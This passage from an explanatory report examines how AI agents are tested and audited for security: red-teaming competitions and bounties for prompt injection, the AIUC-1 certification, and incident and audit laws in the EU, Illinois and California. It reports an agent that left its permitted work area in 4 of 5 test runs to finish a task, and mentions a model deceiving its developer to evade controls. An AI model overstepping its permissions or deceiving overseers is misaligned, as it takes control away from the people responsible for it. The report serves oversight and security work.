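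One round of testing leaves many weaknesses undiscovered. In the first competition, participants kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate until the end, so a few more weeks would probably have produced more successful attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI receive all the data. Each developer receives the attacks on its own models and on open ones. Gray Swan withholds the rest so that developers can't train on the test, but this also means customers can't check most of the results for themselves. At the start of December 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* page listed no post on the results of the later rounds.

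A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Gray Swan's 2026 bounty for indirect prompt injection lasts three weeks and targets the harnesses that customers' agents run in. The earlier competition used scenarios its organisers had built, so the bounty should give a better idea of how well finished products resist attack. Reflection calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, but Reflection is one of the sponsors.

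OpenAI started its own bounty for agent safety on 25 March 2026, according to Digital Applied's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty* (2026), which also mentions a 50% threshold for reproducing an attack. If that means an attack has to work at least half the time, the bounty excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works once in ten attempts would not qualify, yet an attacker who tried it 25 times would have about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once.

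Tests of Reflection's model Beam show what outside attackers can add to a company's own testing. In Reflection's tests, with a short security policy in the agent's prompt, one fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time on one set of tasks and never on another. Reflection also hired Gray Swan, whose automated attacker made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual injection attempts rarely worked, but Reflection acknowledges that a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. The two sets of tests used different harnesses, so the attacks alone do not explain the difference in results.

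Gray Swan also tested Beam for failures without an attacker. In one exercise, the agent could finish its task only by leaving the area it had permission to work in, and it left that area in 4 of 5 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 28% to over 99%, but the result is enough reason for a customer not to rely on an instruction alone to keep the agent within its permissions.

### AIUC-1

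AIUC-1 is a 2025 certification for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also insures agents. The security executive Lenny Zeltser describes it in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The certification has more than 50 controls in six areas, which AIUC has matched to OWASP's agent list and MITRE's ATLAS.

An accredited auditor collects evidence about the vendor's controls and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent itself. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. A vendor could therefore have excellent paperwork and still fail the attack tests, or pass them with poor paperwork.

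AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, so it can catch a weakness introduced by an update within about three months. But the certificate reflects only the yearly audit. Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly results.

Buyers should also check what the audit covered, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools, data and settings to include. The maker of the email assistant could certify it without the calendar connector, then sell it with the connector. Zeltser recommends asking exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and distrusting a report that refers only to "the agent".

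### Reports of incidents and vulnerabilities

New laws require much faster reporting than the 70-day median in Manifold Security's ledger, but only for a narrow set of events.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to national incident-response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

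The Act also requires reports of severe security incidents, but not of flaws that only researchers have exploited. Microsoft would probably not have had to report EchoLeak, since it knew of no attacks on customers, even though makers of similar assistants would have had good reason to want the details at once.

Illinois has a 72-hour deadline too, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and a 24-hour one where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" is much narrower than the name suggests. It covers:

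- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

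Neither the deletion of PocketOS's database and its backups nor the theft of a company's email by prompt injection meets any of these conditions. Reporting most of the failures in the incident collections would therefore remain voluntary.

The reports may not help testers much either. A developer has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It doesn't have to record the model version, the connected tools or the permissions. Another company would need those details to check its own product. The reports are exempt from Illinois's freedom-of-information law, and the first public summary is due by January 2029.

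### Illinois's yearly audit

The same Act is the first in a US state to require an outside audit of this kind. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent. From 1 January 2028, the requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations.

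The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety section, including whether it has followed its own published framework for catastrophic risk, and assesses the company's internal controls. The audit covers how a company manages extreme risks, so it does not replace a security test of an application. A developer could pass it while selling an assistant that an attacker can take over with an email. The Act does not cover companies that build assistants on someone else's model.

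The Act also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. But each large developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Connecting an unchanged model to a mailbox would probably not require a new report, because the model itself has not been modified.

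Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that must be audited, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. The published report may put more pressure on developers than the fine does.

### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator McNerney's office presents one of them, SB 813, as evidence that the state is taking the lead on assessing AI safety risks. But the law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require anyone to undergo an assessment.

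It instead requires a state agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, the criteria for becoming an "independent verification organization", an auditor with proven expertise in AI risk. Companies have one modest reason to hire such an auditor: if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The law covers AI systems as well as models, so an auditor could examine a finished email assistant. In this respect it fits application risks better than the Illinois law does.

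From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Each audit report must describe what the auditor did not assess and any "material gaps" in the evidence or access. The auditor gives the report to the company, but the law does not require either of them to publish it.

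The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of the bill as premature. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a committee hearing, the Chamber argued that nobody yet has objective standards for judging an auditor's work. The final text partly supports that argument, because it requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". A register can still give customers somewhere to complain and the state a way to remove a dishonest auditor, but it can't show whether a registered auditor's attack tests are any good.

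Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards later audit requirements. That seems right, because California has so far mainly regulated who may perform audits, without specifying what companies must submit for audit.

### How old an audit gets

Suppose a company releases a new version every month, and an auditor examines the newest one once a year. On the day of the audit, the audited version is current. Just before the next audit, it is 11 releases old. The average over the year is

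$$\frac{0+1+2+\dots+11}{12} = 5.5 \text{ releases}.$$

With *n* releases between reviews, the average is (*n* − 1)/2, so more frequent reviews help a great deal:

| Schedule | Reviews per year | Releases since the last review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | 1 | 0 to 11 | 5.5 |
| Quarterly test | 4 | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| Review before every release | 12 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that the result appears on the day of the review. Illinois gives developers 30 days to publish after they receive the auditor's report. If the auditor also needed two months to write it, a reader would be relying on a report about a version 3 to 14 releases old, or 8.5 on average.

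Counting releases is misleading because some affect an audit more than others. An audit may remain valid after 11 updates that correct menu wording, but a single update that adds a calendar connector can invalidate its attack tests. A review that starts when the product changes would examine the connector before anyone used it, whereas a yearly audit might not reach it for 11 months.

Change-triggered reviews work best when important changes are fairly rare and someone notices each one. Many companies would struggle to notice them all. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* reports on a briefing from the AIUC-1 Consortium, in which only 21% of executives claimed complete visibility into what their agents could access, which tools they used and what permissions they had. Change-triggered reviews also miss new attack methods, so companies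 still need regular tests with new attacks.

Too many changes can overwhelm the reviewers. If a large company's agents go through 40 changes a month and its reviewers can handle 30, the backlog grows by 10 a month. After a year, 120 changes are waiting, which is four months' work. A new change is then in use without review for longer than it would have been under a quarterly schedule. If the company instead blocks each change until it is reviewed, reviewers will face considerable pressure to approve changes without reading them.

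Automation can do some of this work. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, told Help Net Security that changes to a model, prompt or agent should automatically trigger a prepared set of attacks. Experts would then review only the results that differ meaningfully from the last run. She would test agents with sensitive data or access to live systems continuously, and sample the others from time to time.

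In the example above, if automated tests cleared three-quarters of the changes, the reviewers could properly examine the remaining 10 a month. The weak point is the prepared set of attacks, since a system may pass only because the set is old. Testers would have to add new attacks from competitions and incidents regularly.

### Whether any of this reduces incidents

There is hardly any evidence yet on whether companies that use specific standards such as AIUC-1 have lower incident rates than companies that rely on broader ones. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that AIUC-1 is still in early adoption and agent security is "too nascent for that kind of controlled comparison". His lab contributed to the AIUC-1 briefing, and he co-founded Virtue AI, which published a case study on applying structured AI security controls at a financial firm.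 He therefore has little reason to play down the benefits, which makes his statement more credible.

According to Koyejo, early adopters report faster purchasing decisions, clearer preparation for audits and less trouble when they deploy agents in regulated industries. These are advantages for a vendor, but none of them measures security. He also compares specific AI controls to multi-factor authentication, which reduced break-ins in a way that general policy commitments did not. The comparison is plausible for controls such as short-lived credentials but less convincing for the certificate as a whole, since many of its controls concern documents and procedures.

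A proper comparison would need a lot of agents. Suppose 2% of uncertified agents have a serious incident each year and certification halves this to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.01 \times 0.99)}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300 \text{ agents}.$$

Even then, companies that seek certification may have been more careful to begin with. They may also detect and report more of their incidents, which would make them look worse. A cheaper study could give the same adaptive attackers access to certified and uncertified agents and compare how often they succeed. This would measure resistance to attack directly, but not the everyday mistakes that cause much of the recorded harm.

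### Who pays, and what the auditor gets to see

The company being audited usually pays the auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result and any financial interest between the auditor and the company. SB 813 applies a similar rule on fees to its designated auditors. These bans remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, and the Illinois audit rules never require a developer to change auditors.

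AIUC does more than an ordinary auditor. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they lose money if certified agents fail. That argument is fair for vendors that buy AIUC's insurance, up to the limits of the policy, but much weaker for vendors that only want the certificate. Vendors also have a say in the standard. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium, lists Salesforce and HubSpot among the members that developed it.

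Competitions also take sponsors' money. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund the $171,800 in prizes for a 2025 contest. But the judges came from the British and American government institutes, and participants earned money only by breaking models. For testing whether a model can resist attack, that is a better incentive than an auditor has, since an auditor who finds nothing may win repeat business.

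Under AB 1405, an auditor may not assess its own work or assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, held a responsible job at the company in the area under audit. An earlier version also stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit, so an auditor could accept one as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

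An independent auditor can do little without enough access. In Illinois, the developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict notes and copies. Developers have good reason to protect their secrets, but these limits make it harder for the auditor to consult a specialist or compare one year with the next. The Act also refers only to materials, and doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to test the model by attacking it.

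Outside evaluators who work inside a company could avoid some of these limits. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators with standing access could test a new tool or permission before release, which a yearly audit can't do. But they would depend on the company for that access, so it matters whether they can choose their own tests and publish a bad result without permission. Unlike the audits in Illinois, this arrangement is voluntary, so a company that disliked the findings could end it.
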